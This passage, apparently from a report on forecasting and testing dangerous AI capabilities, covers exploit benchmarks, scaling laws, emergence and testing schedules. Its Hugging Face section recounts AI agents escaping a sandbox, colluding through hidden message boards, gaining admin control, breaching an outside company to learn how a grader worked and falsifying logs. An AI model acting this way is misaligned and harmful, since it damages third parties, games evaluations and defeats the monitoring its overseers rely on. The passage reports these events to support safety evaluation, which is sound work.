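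If the benchmark had recorded only full control, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GLM 5.1 would all have scored zero in the standard set-up. The tiers show that they reached tier 3 on 16, 12 and 3 flaws respectively. A model can improve a great deal at each stage before it completes a single exploit. Suppose a model always reaches the flawed code and then has a 30% chance of climbing each of the four remaining tiers. It takes full control 0.3^4, or 0.8%, of the time, and has a 72% chance of not taking control through any of the 41 flaws. At 55% per tier, it would take control through about four flaws, and at 80% through about 17. The final score would stay near zero and then jump, even though the model could reach tier 4 on about 12 flaws from the start.

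Adding up the 16 checks would lose some of this information. A model that passed every check in the three lowest tiers would score nine out of 16, or 56%, without having got past the engine's sandbox. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), a paper on long exploitation tasks, avoids this problem by separately reporting the share of runs that reach either of the top two tiers. The paper reports this share because several public models reach tier 3 but struggle to go further.

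The benchmark also covers only one program. Public models got much further on flaws involving a format called WebAssembly than on other flaws, so a different mix could noticeably change the score. Because the model receives the fix, a high score doesn't show that it could have found the flaw itself.

### Looking for capabilities nobody listed

A tiered test gives early warning only of a capability that someone has thought to test for. Developers have three main ways to look for others: having a model invent the tests, asking experts to explore freely, and reading records of what models do in training and everyday work.

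Lu, Hu and Clune developed the first approach in *Automated Capability Discovery* (2025). One model acts as the "scientist" and another as the subject, though both can be copies of the same model. The scientist sees a sample of earlier tasks and how the subject did on them, then proposes a new kind of task, with instructions, examples and a way to score the answers. The software compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in its archive and discards it unless a model judges it interestingly different. If the task is kept, the subject attempts it several times, and the software grades the attempts and archives the task with its result. After many rounds, the software groups similar tasks and writes a report on the subject's strengths and failures.

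The researchers ran this on models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. It produced thousands of tasks across dozens of broader areas, and human reviewers mostly agreed with the automated grades. This covers much more than a team could by writing tasks by hand. But the scientist can propose only tasks it can describe and score. If the scientist is a copy of the subject, it may have the same blind spots, and a novel task may have nothing to do with harm. Short tasks for a single model also can't show what it would do over several days with tools, or alongside hundreds of other copies.

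Experts can follow up on something odd, which a fixed procedure can't do. For example, people who experimented with GPT-4 before its chat training reported that it could sometimes identify the author of a draft from the writing alone. A list of dangerous capabilities might well omit this ability, although it could help someone unmask an anonymous writer. Such reports are anecdotes and rarely include how often the model failed. Experts also tend to look within their own subjects, and a few weeks of exploration cover very little of what millions of users will try.

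Transcripts record what a model did, including things nobody was testing for. They can include the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Their main limitation is that they don't show a capability until the model uses it. There are also too many to read. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by an organisation that tests AI systems, drew on about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Over six days the investigators, including a researcher from Redwood Research, used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. They had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents under investigation had also falsified some of the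 recorded actions.

### The Hugging Face incident

METR was investigating the break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI gave its own account in a technical report in August 2026. OpenAI's models ran as agents, with software that let them use tools and work through long tasks by themselves. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but they could all install software from the same server.

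| 2026 | What the agents were doing | What OpenAI's staff knew |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | In training, an agent with a task it could not complete tried to get through the shared server to the internet, and failed. Others began leaving notes for each other on the server. | The report mentions no one noticing. |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the server. | Around this time, a team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access. |
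| 26–27 June | Agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the server. | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the test and found the message board. On-call staff advised that the test need not stop. |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashed the server. | Responders found the administrator-level break-in, rebuilt the server and blocked the known flaws. Leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that the messaging existed or mattered. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. |
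| 8–10 July | Agents regained internet access, set up new message boards and found Hugging Face login credentials that people had left exposed online. | The report mentions no alert. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and took private data and code. | The report mentions no alert. |
| 16–17 July | The attack on Hugging Face had ended. | Hugging Face announced a breach. OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected. |
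| 19–20 July | Agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems. | A new alert led staff to stop the test. The next day they found evidence linking their agents to the breach. |

METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most were trying to cheat on ExploitGym. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, at least some of which are impossible. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents had worked out how to produce the flags without exploiting the intended flaws, but their reasoning shows that they expected a grader to check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for information about that grader. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check,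 so an agent could have got full marks without exploiting the intended flaw, and its score would not have measured its ability to do so.

Part of what the agents did relied on a capability OpenAI was already looking for. OpenAI was running ExploitGym to find out how well its models could exploit flaws, and had turned off its usual cyber filters to see the models' full ability. The incident added the important finding that this ability extended to well-defended systems in the real world.

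Large-scale cooperation is a better candidate for an unlisted capability. METR concluded that the agents together reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long time. Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own attempts so that the others could learn from the results. ExploitGym scores each agent separately, so it could not have measured what the group added. METR is cautious about how much the cooperation achieved, because the agents never found a general way to fool the grader during the period METR studied. The behaviour was also partly foreseeable, because OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool. OpenAI believes that the improvised messaging grew out of this training.

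The incident also involved agents' propensity to break into outside systems. In later experiments, OpenAI found that this propensity could fall more than a hundredfold during ExploitGym when agents ran with the instructions and software it uses in its products.

None of this explains why the agents were still running in July. Staff had seen the message board on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, and could have stopped the test then without knowing more about what the models could do. OpenAI acknowledges some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It also says its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what to look for, and METR's investigation did not cover it.

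The monitoring that OpenAI lacked would also have had to track how serious agents' unauthorised messages were, not just how many they sent. When the company later reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model, it found that the overall rate of these messages had stayed fairly constant, while the rate of more serious ones, such as those sharing data the agents should not have shared, had risen sharply.

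The two failures may have been connected. OpenAI's report doesn't explain why on-call staff let the test continue in June, but if they didn't expect agents to accomplish much by leaving each other notes, the alert would have looked minor. That is a much weaker excuse for resuming testing on 7 July, when responders already had direct evidence that the agents could take over a server and the company had fixed the particular flaws without dealing with the messaging.

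Only OpenAI has provided evidence about the earliest events, because METR concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not examine how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI's account has also changed. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* reported, based on a talk by OpenAI researchers in early August, that staff had noticed nothing for more than a month after 26 May. The technical report, published later in August, said that a team had seen some of the activity around 26 May.

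OpenAI could have turned that team's observation into a test. Evaluators would give a group of agents on a properly isolated network separate tasks, some of them impossible, and a shared server where they could leave files. They would count how often the agents began to communicate, and compare the number of tasks the group solved with the number solved by the same number of agents who could not communicate. Running the same test on earlier checkpoints would show when the behaviour began.

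## Forecasting capabilities before training

Evaluators can test a model only once it exists. By then, its developer has paid for most of the training and may have let the model run programs on real computers. An earlier forecast would give the developer time to secure the weights, build safeguards or change its plans. Researchers can forecast a model's average prediction error well. They have had much less success forecasting particular abilities, and they disagree about whether this is because of the abilities themselves or the way they are tested.

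### What scaling laws predict

A model's loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 11% gives a loss of 2.2. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to several models, that relates this average to their size, their data or the amount of computation in their training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses this version:

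L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the amount of training computation, b is a negative number, and c is the loss that would remain however much computation the developer used. Suppose c is 1.6, b is −0.05 and a small model has a loss of 2.6. Each tenfold increase in computation shrinks the part of the loss above 1.6 by 11%. A model trained with 10,000 times as much computation would have a loss of about 2.23.

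Even with a perfect forecast of this number, a developer couldn't predict when a particular ability will appear. As with the index of 100 tasks discussed earlier, a change in one skill barely changes the average. If one token in 100,000 depends on knowing how to write exploits, and the loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 1, the average loss falls by 0.00004.

The developer would also need to know how low the loss must fall before the model succeeds. Suppose the loss in the example has reached 2.25 and a skill appears at 2.20. Reaching that loss takes five times as much computation, compared with 28 times as much if the skill appears at 2.15. A developer that quadruples its computation every year would reach the first threshold in 14 months and the second in 29, so an error of 0.05 in the threshold moves the forecast date by more than a year.

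Better algorithms and data can make dangerous capabilities appear sooner, because they let a developer reach the same loss with less computation. Forecasters account for this by using effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for such improvements. A scaling law fitted to pretraining also leaves out any gains from post-training.

### The GPT-4 forecasts

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code using a formula fitted to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's computation. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and it was very close.

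OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's programming ability, at a time when forecasts of abilities were rarer. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that solve it. Using models trained with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's computation, OpenAI found that the average of −log(pass rate) across problems fell roughly as αC^(−k), where C is the training computation and α and k are positive constants. For example, suppose that k is 0.15 and a small model's typical pass rate is 5%, which makes −log(pass rate) about 3.0. With 1,000 times as much computation, that value would fall to about 1.06, which is a pass rate of about 35%.

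OpenAI recorded its predictions before training finished. It sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and published a chart for one of them, where the forecast was very accurate. It reported that its forecasts for four of the other groups were almost as accurate, but that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The company also described a task called Hindsight Neglect, in which a model must judge whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on this task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

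A more serious limitation for safety is that OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems out of its forecast. The method works only if every model solves every problem at least once, because otherwise there is no pass rate to extrapolate. If a small model succeeds once in a million attempts, evaluators may need millions of attempts to see a success. The method therefore can't forecast dangerous capabilities that no small model has shown. In 2023, OpenAI wrote that some capabilities remained hard to predict.

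### The dispute over emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) lists dozens of abilities that only larger models had, and argues that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they were trained with about 2 × 10^22 operations, and Google's LaMDA models until about 10^23. A forecast for LaMDA based on GPT-3 would therefore have underestimated the training needed by a factor of about five.

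Their survey also reports that GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason, but Google's larger model PaLM later beat chance without any major change to the architecture. The model size at which a capability appears is not fixed. A medium-sized PaLM model beat chance on 14 tasks on which larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models had not, possibly because it had better training data.

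In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If a task needs L correct tokens in a row and the model gets each one right with probability p, it completes the task with a probability of roughly p^L. For a task of 20 tokens, the formula gives:

| Accuracy on each token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all 20 are right |
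|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily from one model to the next, while the success rate stays near zero and then climbs quickly. Small tests make the climb look more abrupt. At an accuracy of 0.70 per token, a model completes the task 0.08% of the time, so it has a 92% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. On a test of 10,000 questions, it would succeed about eight times on average.

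Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether apparent jumps in ability depend on how performance is measured, using GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jumps became smooth curves. When they used many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a set of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. They also produced apparent emergence in image models by choosing a strict enough score. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities.

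The p^L formula is an approximation, because it assumes that errors are independent, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't. Their explanation is still convincing for long answers that have to match exactly, but it is less convincing as an account of every jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, lists tasks that still seem to jump, including modular arithmetic and some translation tasks. It also criticises the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for emergence. The statistic divides the total improvement by the typical step between models. If four successive models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total improvement is 85 points and the typical step is 10, so the statistic is 8.5. That was too low to count as emergence, even though the last model scores far above the others.

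In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models' abilities with their loss instead of their size. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of tasks. On eight sets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, exam questions and mathematical word problems in both languages, the models scored no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

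On the exam questions, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability that a model gave the correct option. They also tried the Brier score, a squared error (lower is better) that Schaeffer and colleagues had used to smooth out LaMDA's jumps. With four options, a model that picks one at random with complete certainty scores 1.5 on average, and a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. A model can therefore halve its Brier score without learning anything about the answers. In Du and colleagues' tests, the score improved before the threshold but was no better than 0.75 until the loss fell to about 2.2. This weakens the evidence from LaMDA's smooth improvement, though it doesn't prove that LaMDA also improved without learning anything about the answers.

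Because models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights all began to improve at about the same loss, a developer might be able to train a small model for long enough to find such a threshold, then use a scaling law to predict when a larger model will reach it. The small model would need a great deal of data, since Du and colleagues' 28 smaller runs, with up to 500 billion tokens each, stayed near chance on all four sets. The developer also couldn't apply the threshold to another company's models, because loss depends on the training text and on how it is split into tokens.

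Chance also affects whether a model acquires a capability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in random choices such as their starting weights. On addition problems longer than those in training, the results fell into separate clusters, even on a continuous measure (the model's worst loss on any token of the answer). *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied language models of five sizes, with ten random starts for each. It found that abilities can appear abruptly during training, when a model learns which earlier tokens matter for the task. If 10% of runs at one size acquire a skill, 40% at the next and 80% at the largest, the average over many runs rises smoothly, but a developer that trains one large model sees only one outcome. Its forecast should give the probability that the model acquires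 the skill rather than a score. These experiments used small models, with at most 410 million weights in the second paper, so the role of chance in the largest models remains uncertain.

### Why the dispute matters less for safety

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that whether a jump is a mirage also depends on what counts as mastering the task. An exploit with 19 correct steps out of 20 usually doesn't work. People who run a hospital network care whether attacks succeed, so the all-or-nothing score is the right one for them. If that score rises from 1% to 36% between two models, they face a sudden increase in danger, even if the underlying skill improved smoothly.

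Schaeffer and colleagues' argument suggests that developers might get some warning. If accuracy on each step improves smoothly, a developer can track it while complete successes are still rare, much as *ExploitBench* does with its tiers. But someone must already have chosen the task and measured the steps, and the forecast has to be precise. If a developer predicts a per-step accuracy of 0.95, give or take 0.02, the success rate on a 20-step task could be anywhere from 23% to 54%.

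A low success rate can also be dangerous if an attacker can easily make many attempts, as in the earlier example of an exploit that works once in 300 tries. Before forecasting, a developer should therefore choose the score that best matches the harm.

### Forecasting one model from others

Developers train few models of their own at different sizes, which makes it hard to tell a jump from a steep curve. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used models that other people had already trained. Their method has four steps:

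1. Collect scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. They used 77 models from 21 families.
2. Combine the scores into a few general measures of capability. Three measures accounted for about 97% of the variation between models, and the first alone for nearly 80%.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve that relates these measures to success on the harder task, using only the weaker models.
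4. Use the curve to predict how stronger models will do.

Converting each success rate p to ln(p/(1 − p)) turns the S-shaped curve into a straight line. Suppose three weak models, equally spaced on the general measure, succeed 2%, 4% and 8% of the time. On the converted scale they rise by about 0.72 per step. Extending the line gives a predicted success rate of 43% after three more steps and 87% after six. If the third model's true rate were 6%, the predictions would be 26% and 66%, so a forecaster needs enough test questions to tell 6% from 8%.

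Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 models trained with no more computation than the smallest Llama 2 model, then predicted how 30 stronger models would score on four tasks from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities. For the two arithmetic tasks, they fitted the curves to even weaker models because some of the 47 already had nearly perfect scores. The forecasts were accurate, and much better than forecasts from training computation alone. The researchers also published their curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, the largest of which had 405 billion weights. The predictions held up well, which is good evidence because nobody could have adjusted the curves to fit models that didn't yet exist.

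However, the method uses the stronger model's own scores on standard tests, so it can predict the result of a difficult or expensive test from cheap ones only once the model exists. To forecast before training, a developer must first predict the standard test scores. This is possible because they rise quite regularly with computation within a family of models, but it adds another source of error.

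Ruan and colleagues also used weaker models to accurately predict the overall scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one set of agent tasks, and of GPT-4 on another. The programming test contributed strongly to both predictions. These results are encouraging, but there are only three of them, and averages over many tasks are easier to predict than any one dangerous skill. Ruan and colleagues also predicted how much prompting stronger models to reason step by step would improve their performance, which could help a developer estimate future gains from elicitation.

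Kearns's model, described earlier, outperformed Ruan and colleagues' method on tests left out of the fitting. Kearns argues that the general measures in Ruan and colleagues' method fit the chosen tests too closely. Forecasters interested in weapons or cyber attacks have particular reason to prefer Kearns's model, because the standard tests cover little of either.

Developers need another method when a model is too weak to show any sign of an ability. Fine-tuning, or further training, on examples of a single task can make the ability appear in a weaker model. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) describes a forecast based on this effect. Researchers fine-tune several models with different amounts of data and record the pretraining loss at which each amount first produces above-chance results. They then fit a curve, which they call an emergence law, and extend it to the tiny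 amount of data that fits in a prompt.

Suppose the ability appears at a pretraining loss of 2.26 with 10,000 examples, 2.24 with 1,000 and 2.22 with 100. Extending the pattern to 10 examples, about as many as a user might put in a prompt, gives 2.20. Under the scaling law from the first example, the developer would get its warning from a model with a loss of 2.26, which takes only about one-seventh of the computation needed for 2.20. It would see no sign of the ability in a model much weaker than that.

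This method has two further difficulties when the capability is dangerous. It requires thousands of examples of the task, and collecting that many working exploits or weapons protocols is itself risky. Fine-tuning on them may also teach the model a skill that ordinary training would never have produced, making the forecast a false alarm.

### Trends over time

Forecasters can also plot results against release dates, which they know even when a company discloses nothing about its training. Many use METR's time horizon for agents, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled human would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives different doubling times for the 50% horizon depending on where the data begin. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in the same table, and the last column shows how long each trend would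 take to rise from that to 40 hours, a working week.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time from 320 minutes to 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 570 days |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 381 days |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 259 days |

The choice of starting year moves the forecast by ten months, more than measurement errors do. In March 2026, METR corrected its method and lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, which is about a third of a doubling, or a month on the fastest trend. Forecasters should give the whole range unless they have good reason to think that progress changed speed in a particular year. New data may not settle this soon, because the best models now exceed what METR's tasks can measure reliably.

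AISI had a similar experience with cyber tasks. Its estimate of the doubling time for task length fell from 8 months to 4.7 months, and then two models exceeded both trends. Over two years, task length would grow eightfold on the slower trend and about 34-fold on the faster one. A company that had planned its safeguards around the first estimate would have been late. The revised estimate may also be too slow, but two models are too few to show whether progress has sped up again or whether both were unusually good.

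Time trends also describe how well the best models do on a certain kind of task, not what a particular model will be able to do. A forecaster can partly address this by using release dates to predict general capability measures like those of Ruan and colleagues, then using those measures to predict the agent's score. But the forecast then carries the uncertainty of both predictions, and it still depends on companies continuing to increase their spending and improve their methods at the recent rate.

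### How to score a forecast

In March 2026, Anthropic forecast that models would become good at exploits but gave no date, so the forecast could hardly have turned out to be wrong. A forecast that others can score needs a stated event, a date range and a probability. For example, a developer might forecast a 60% chance that its best model will take full control of the program on at least 10 of *ExploitBench*'s 41 flaws between 1 January and 30 June 2027. The developer should also set the number of attempts, the scaffold and the computing time in advance, so that it can't later choose conditions that make the forecast look right.

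One correct forecast is weak evidence of skill, so the developer should keep a record of every forecast. Suppose it considers 20 capabilities and warns that eight of them will appear within a year. Five of those eight appear, as do two others. The developer has made three false alarms and missed two of the seven capabilities that appeared, so it was right about 15 of the 20, or 75%. Someone who never gave a warning would have been right about 13, or 65%, but would have missed all seven. The overall percentage makes the two look similar, so the developer should publish the misses and false alarms separately.

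Developers can use the Brier score to evaluate the probabilities. For a single yes-or-no event, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 in the first case and 0.36 in the second. Averaged over many forecasts, the score should at least be lower than that of someone who gives every capability the same probability, based on how often such capabilities have appeared before.

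The record should also include how much warning each forecast gave. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, compared two rules for predicting, within a single training run of a small language model, when an ability would form. Both ranked the runs equally well, but one typically gave 975 training steps of warning and the other only 50. On a different training language, the warning sign behind the rule that gave more warning, when used alone, gave a false alarm in all ten runs in which Howe had blocked the ability from forming. A developer that tested its rule only on runs where the ability formed would not have discovered these false alarms.

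## Choosing when to test

Even a good forecast rarely gives the month in which a capability will appear. A developer therefore has to test repeatedly, and early enough to strengthen its safeguards before they are needed. It can't run every test all the time, because thorough assessments take specialists and computing power away from other work.

### Thresholds and safety buffers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set each capability threshold at the level where a model would become meaningfully riskier under the existing safeguards, which the company would then have to upgrade. One current threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

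A developer acts on a test result below the threshold, because waiting until a test shows that a model has reached it would often be too late. The model might have reached the threshold months before the test, and safeguards take time to build. The margin between the lower result and the threshold is the safety buffer. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls the lower result an "alert threshold". It should warn staff that a model may reach the real threshold before the next full assessment.

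Some thresholds leave little room for a buffer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats AI research as automated if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is a plausible cause. By the time the company could measure such a doubling, the safeguards would already be late. The definition also includes a doubling that the company expects, but this helps only if its forecasts are accurate. Anthropic acknowledges that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

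Anthropic's 2025 policy included an earlier threshold, the ability to complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that couldn't do these was clearly far from automating research. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, as METR measured it, fell within that range, so Anthropic could no longer rely on the threshold to show that a model was far from automating research. Google DeepMind added a lower set of thresholds in April 2026, which it calls "tracked capability levels".

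### How large the buffer has to be

Suppose a model scores just below the alert threshold. The developer carries on, the model improves past that level the next day, and nobody finds out until the next test. The developer then needs time to respond. The buffer has to cover growth over both periods:

growth = 2^((test interval + response time) / doubling time)

If a time horizon doubles every 4 months, it grows by a factor of 1.7 between tests 3 months apart and 2.8 between tests 6 months apart. If tests are 3 months apart and responding takes another 2 months, the buffer must cover 5 months of growth, a factor of about 2.4. The table compares these figures with those for the slowest and fastest of METR's doubling times from the previous section.

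| Doubling time | 3 months | 6 months | 3 months, plus 2 to respond | 6 months, plus 2 to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 4 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 89 days | 2.0 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 6.7 |

Suppose a developer sets its threshold at a time horizon of 40 hours, tests every 3 months and needs 2 months to respond. It should act when a test shows a time horizon of about 17 hours if the doubling time is 4 months, or about 12 hours if it is 89 days. If it tests only every 6 months and the doubling time is 89 days, it should act at 6 hours. Weak elicitation lowers these figures further. For example, if the best available elicitation would give a time horizon 1.5 times as long as the test result, the developer should act at 11 hours instead of 17.

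These factors apply to the time horizon, which is an average over many tasks, mostly in software. A dangerous capability may grow much faster than the time horizon. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.6 wrote a working exploit in under 1% of attempts and Mythos Preview in about 72%. If Anthropic had set a threshold at 72% and divided it by 2.4, it would have acted at 30%. Opus 4.6 was far below that level, and the next model passed it by a wide margin. A capability may also grow more slowly. If novices who want to make biological weapons mainly lack laboratory skill, a model's time horizon could double twice without making them much more dangerous.

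Capabilities also rise in steps, as new models are trained. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a developer that trains one large model a year would see it rise eightfold from one model to the next. Testing the old model every three months would give no warning of this, so the developer has to test checkpoints of the new one. It should also track partial successes, like those in *ExploitBench*'s lower tiers.

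### Six moments for a test

| When to test | Reason to test then | What the developer may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute has risen by a set factor | Pretraining gains depend heavily on it, and the developer can test before training ends | Gains from post-training or tools that need little computation |
| A set time has passed | Small improvements accumulate, and outsiders can easily check a date | Sudden progress, or a strong model finished just after a test |
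| A training stage has ended | The model has just gained new abilities and has stopped changing | Harm or new abilities early in a long stage |
| Staff are about to start using the model | They will give it real work and access to company systems | Harm during training, and abilities it gains later |
| Outsiders are about to get access | The developer can still withhold the model, and can test the version people will use | Harm during training or internal use |
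| A released model gets a new tool or scaffold | Its abilities can grow without any change to its weights | Tools that outsiders build for themselves |

The first two triggers work best together. Anthropic gives the example of effective compute growing ninefold in a year. At that rate, it quadruples in 7.6 months. A developer that tests at every fourfold rise or every six months, whichever comes first, would therefore test at six months. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and quadruple in 3.8 months, so the fourfold rise would trigger the test.

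### From fixed multiples to judgment

Early company policies used fixed testing intervals and safety buffers. Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to test its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, used a three-month interval and a sixfold buffer, so that tests would give a warning while a model's effective compute was still six times below the threshold. If a developer with that buffer tests at every fourfold rise, it has a factor of 1.5 left, which gives it about two months to respond if effective compute grows ninefold a year.

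Anthropic struggled to keep to the testing schedule and buffer it had set. In a review of the policy's first year, reproduced in Anthropic (2026), the company reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, which gave staff time to improve the elicitation. Some tests still lacked basic methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, and in one area the tests had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. In October 2024, Anthropic moved to a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of post-training improvements. It dropped the fixed buffer because it was not confident how large the buffer should be.

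The rewrite of February 2026 dropped the fourfold trigger and the six-month limit as well. Under the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, an assessment of the dangers from its models and its safeguards against them, every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis in two cases:

- when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public;
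- within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed.

These deadlines apply to publishing an analysis, and Anthropic decides when to run the tests behind it. This flexibility is reasonable because the old fixed interval had led to rushed tests. But outsiders could more easily have checked whether Anthropic kept to a fixed interval than whether it was right about a model being "significantly" more capable.

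Google DeepMind also gave up its fixed numbers. By February 2025, it intended to test its strongest models "regularly", along with any that seemed to be an exceptional advance. Under its current framework, it carries out a full assessment before first releasing a new frontier model outside the company, though it may skip this for low-risk releases such as access for a few trusted testers. For later versions, staff examine various checkpoints when a post-training run ends, using general benchmarks and sometimes short versions of the dangerous-capability tests. They repeat the full assessment only if the model has materially improved and the improvement could undermine the company's reasons for accepting the risk.

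Google DeepMind may test more often or change an alert threshold if faster progress makes the buffer too small. It may also update the alert threshold after a model reaches it, if staff judge that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the real threshold. This is reasonable if the first alert threshold was a poor guess. But if the company raised the threshold after every alert, it would no longer have a buffer, so it should record its reasons for each change.

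OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, calls for automated tests before deployment, followed by expert testing and other more resource-intensive evidence where the company has to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. The company's older Preparedness Framework, which overlaps with this one, has two capability levels. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of 12 companies' policies, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse of a "High" capability before deployment, but requires safeguards for a "Critical" one even during development. OpenAI can therefore test for High capabilities just before release, but has to test for Critical ones earlier, while it is still developing the model.

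In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and early signs that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a broader approach covering both training and deployment, and says the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

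The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, comes closest to covering all six moments. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories carry out a full risk assessment before they put a model on the EU market. They also run lighter tests, which can be automated, at trigger points that they choose and justify in advance. The Code's examples of trigger points are:

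- time;
- training computation;
- stages of development;
- user access;
- computing power at the time of use;
- "affordances", such as new tools.

Signatories repeat the full assessment if they have reason to think that a change has undermined their case for accepting the risk. They also normally update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. As METR notes, they must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, so that they still have a further threshold to test against. Because signatories choose their own trigger points, two companies can follow the Code with very different schedules.

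### Frequent cheap tests and rare full ones

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, advances in reasoning let the company improve models more frequently, sometimes without a major new training run, which is a reason to test more often. Specialists can't repeat months of work for each improvement, so the company uses automated tests that it can run at scale.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are behind the leading ones, shows how a developer can combine the two kinds of test. The developer starts with inexpensive benchmarks and sets limits well below the scores of human experts and older leading models. It doesn't need a full evaluation as long as a model stays under every limit and has had no special training on biological or chemical data. Once a model exceeds any limit, the developer does a full evaluation and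 repeats it after a fourfold rise in effective compute and at least every six months. If it can't confirm within four weeks of starting an evaluation that its security matches the model's capabilities, it stops frontier development until it can.

Running quick tests between full evaluations can reduce the buffer a developer needs. Suppose the time horizon doubles every 4 months, a full evaluation takes one month and responding takes two. With only a full evaluation every 6 months, the buffer must cover 9 months of growth, or a factor of 4.8. With a quick test every week and a full evaluation whenever it raises an alarm, the buffer must cover a little over 3 months, or a factor of 1.75. If the quick test uses weaker elicitation and finds only 60% of the time horizon that a full evaluation would find, the developer has to divide 1.75 by 0.6, which gives a buffer of 2.9, still much smaller than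 4.8.

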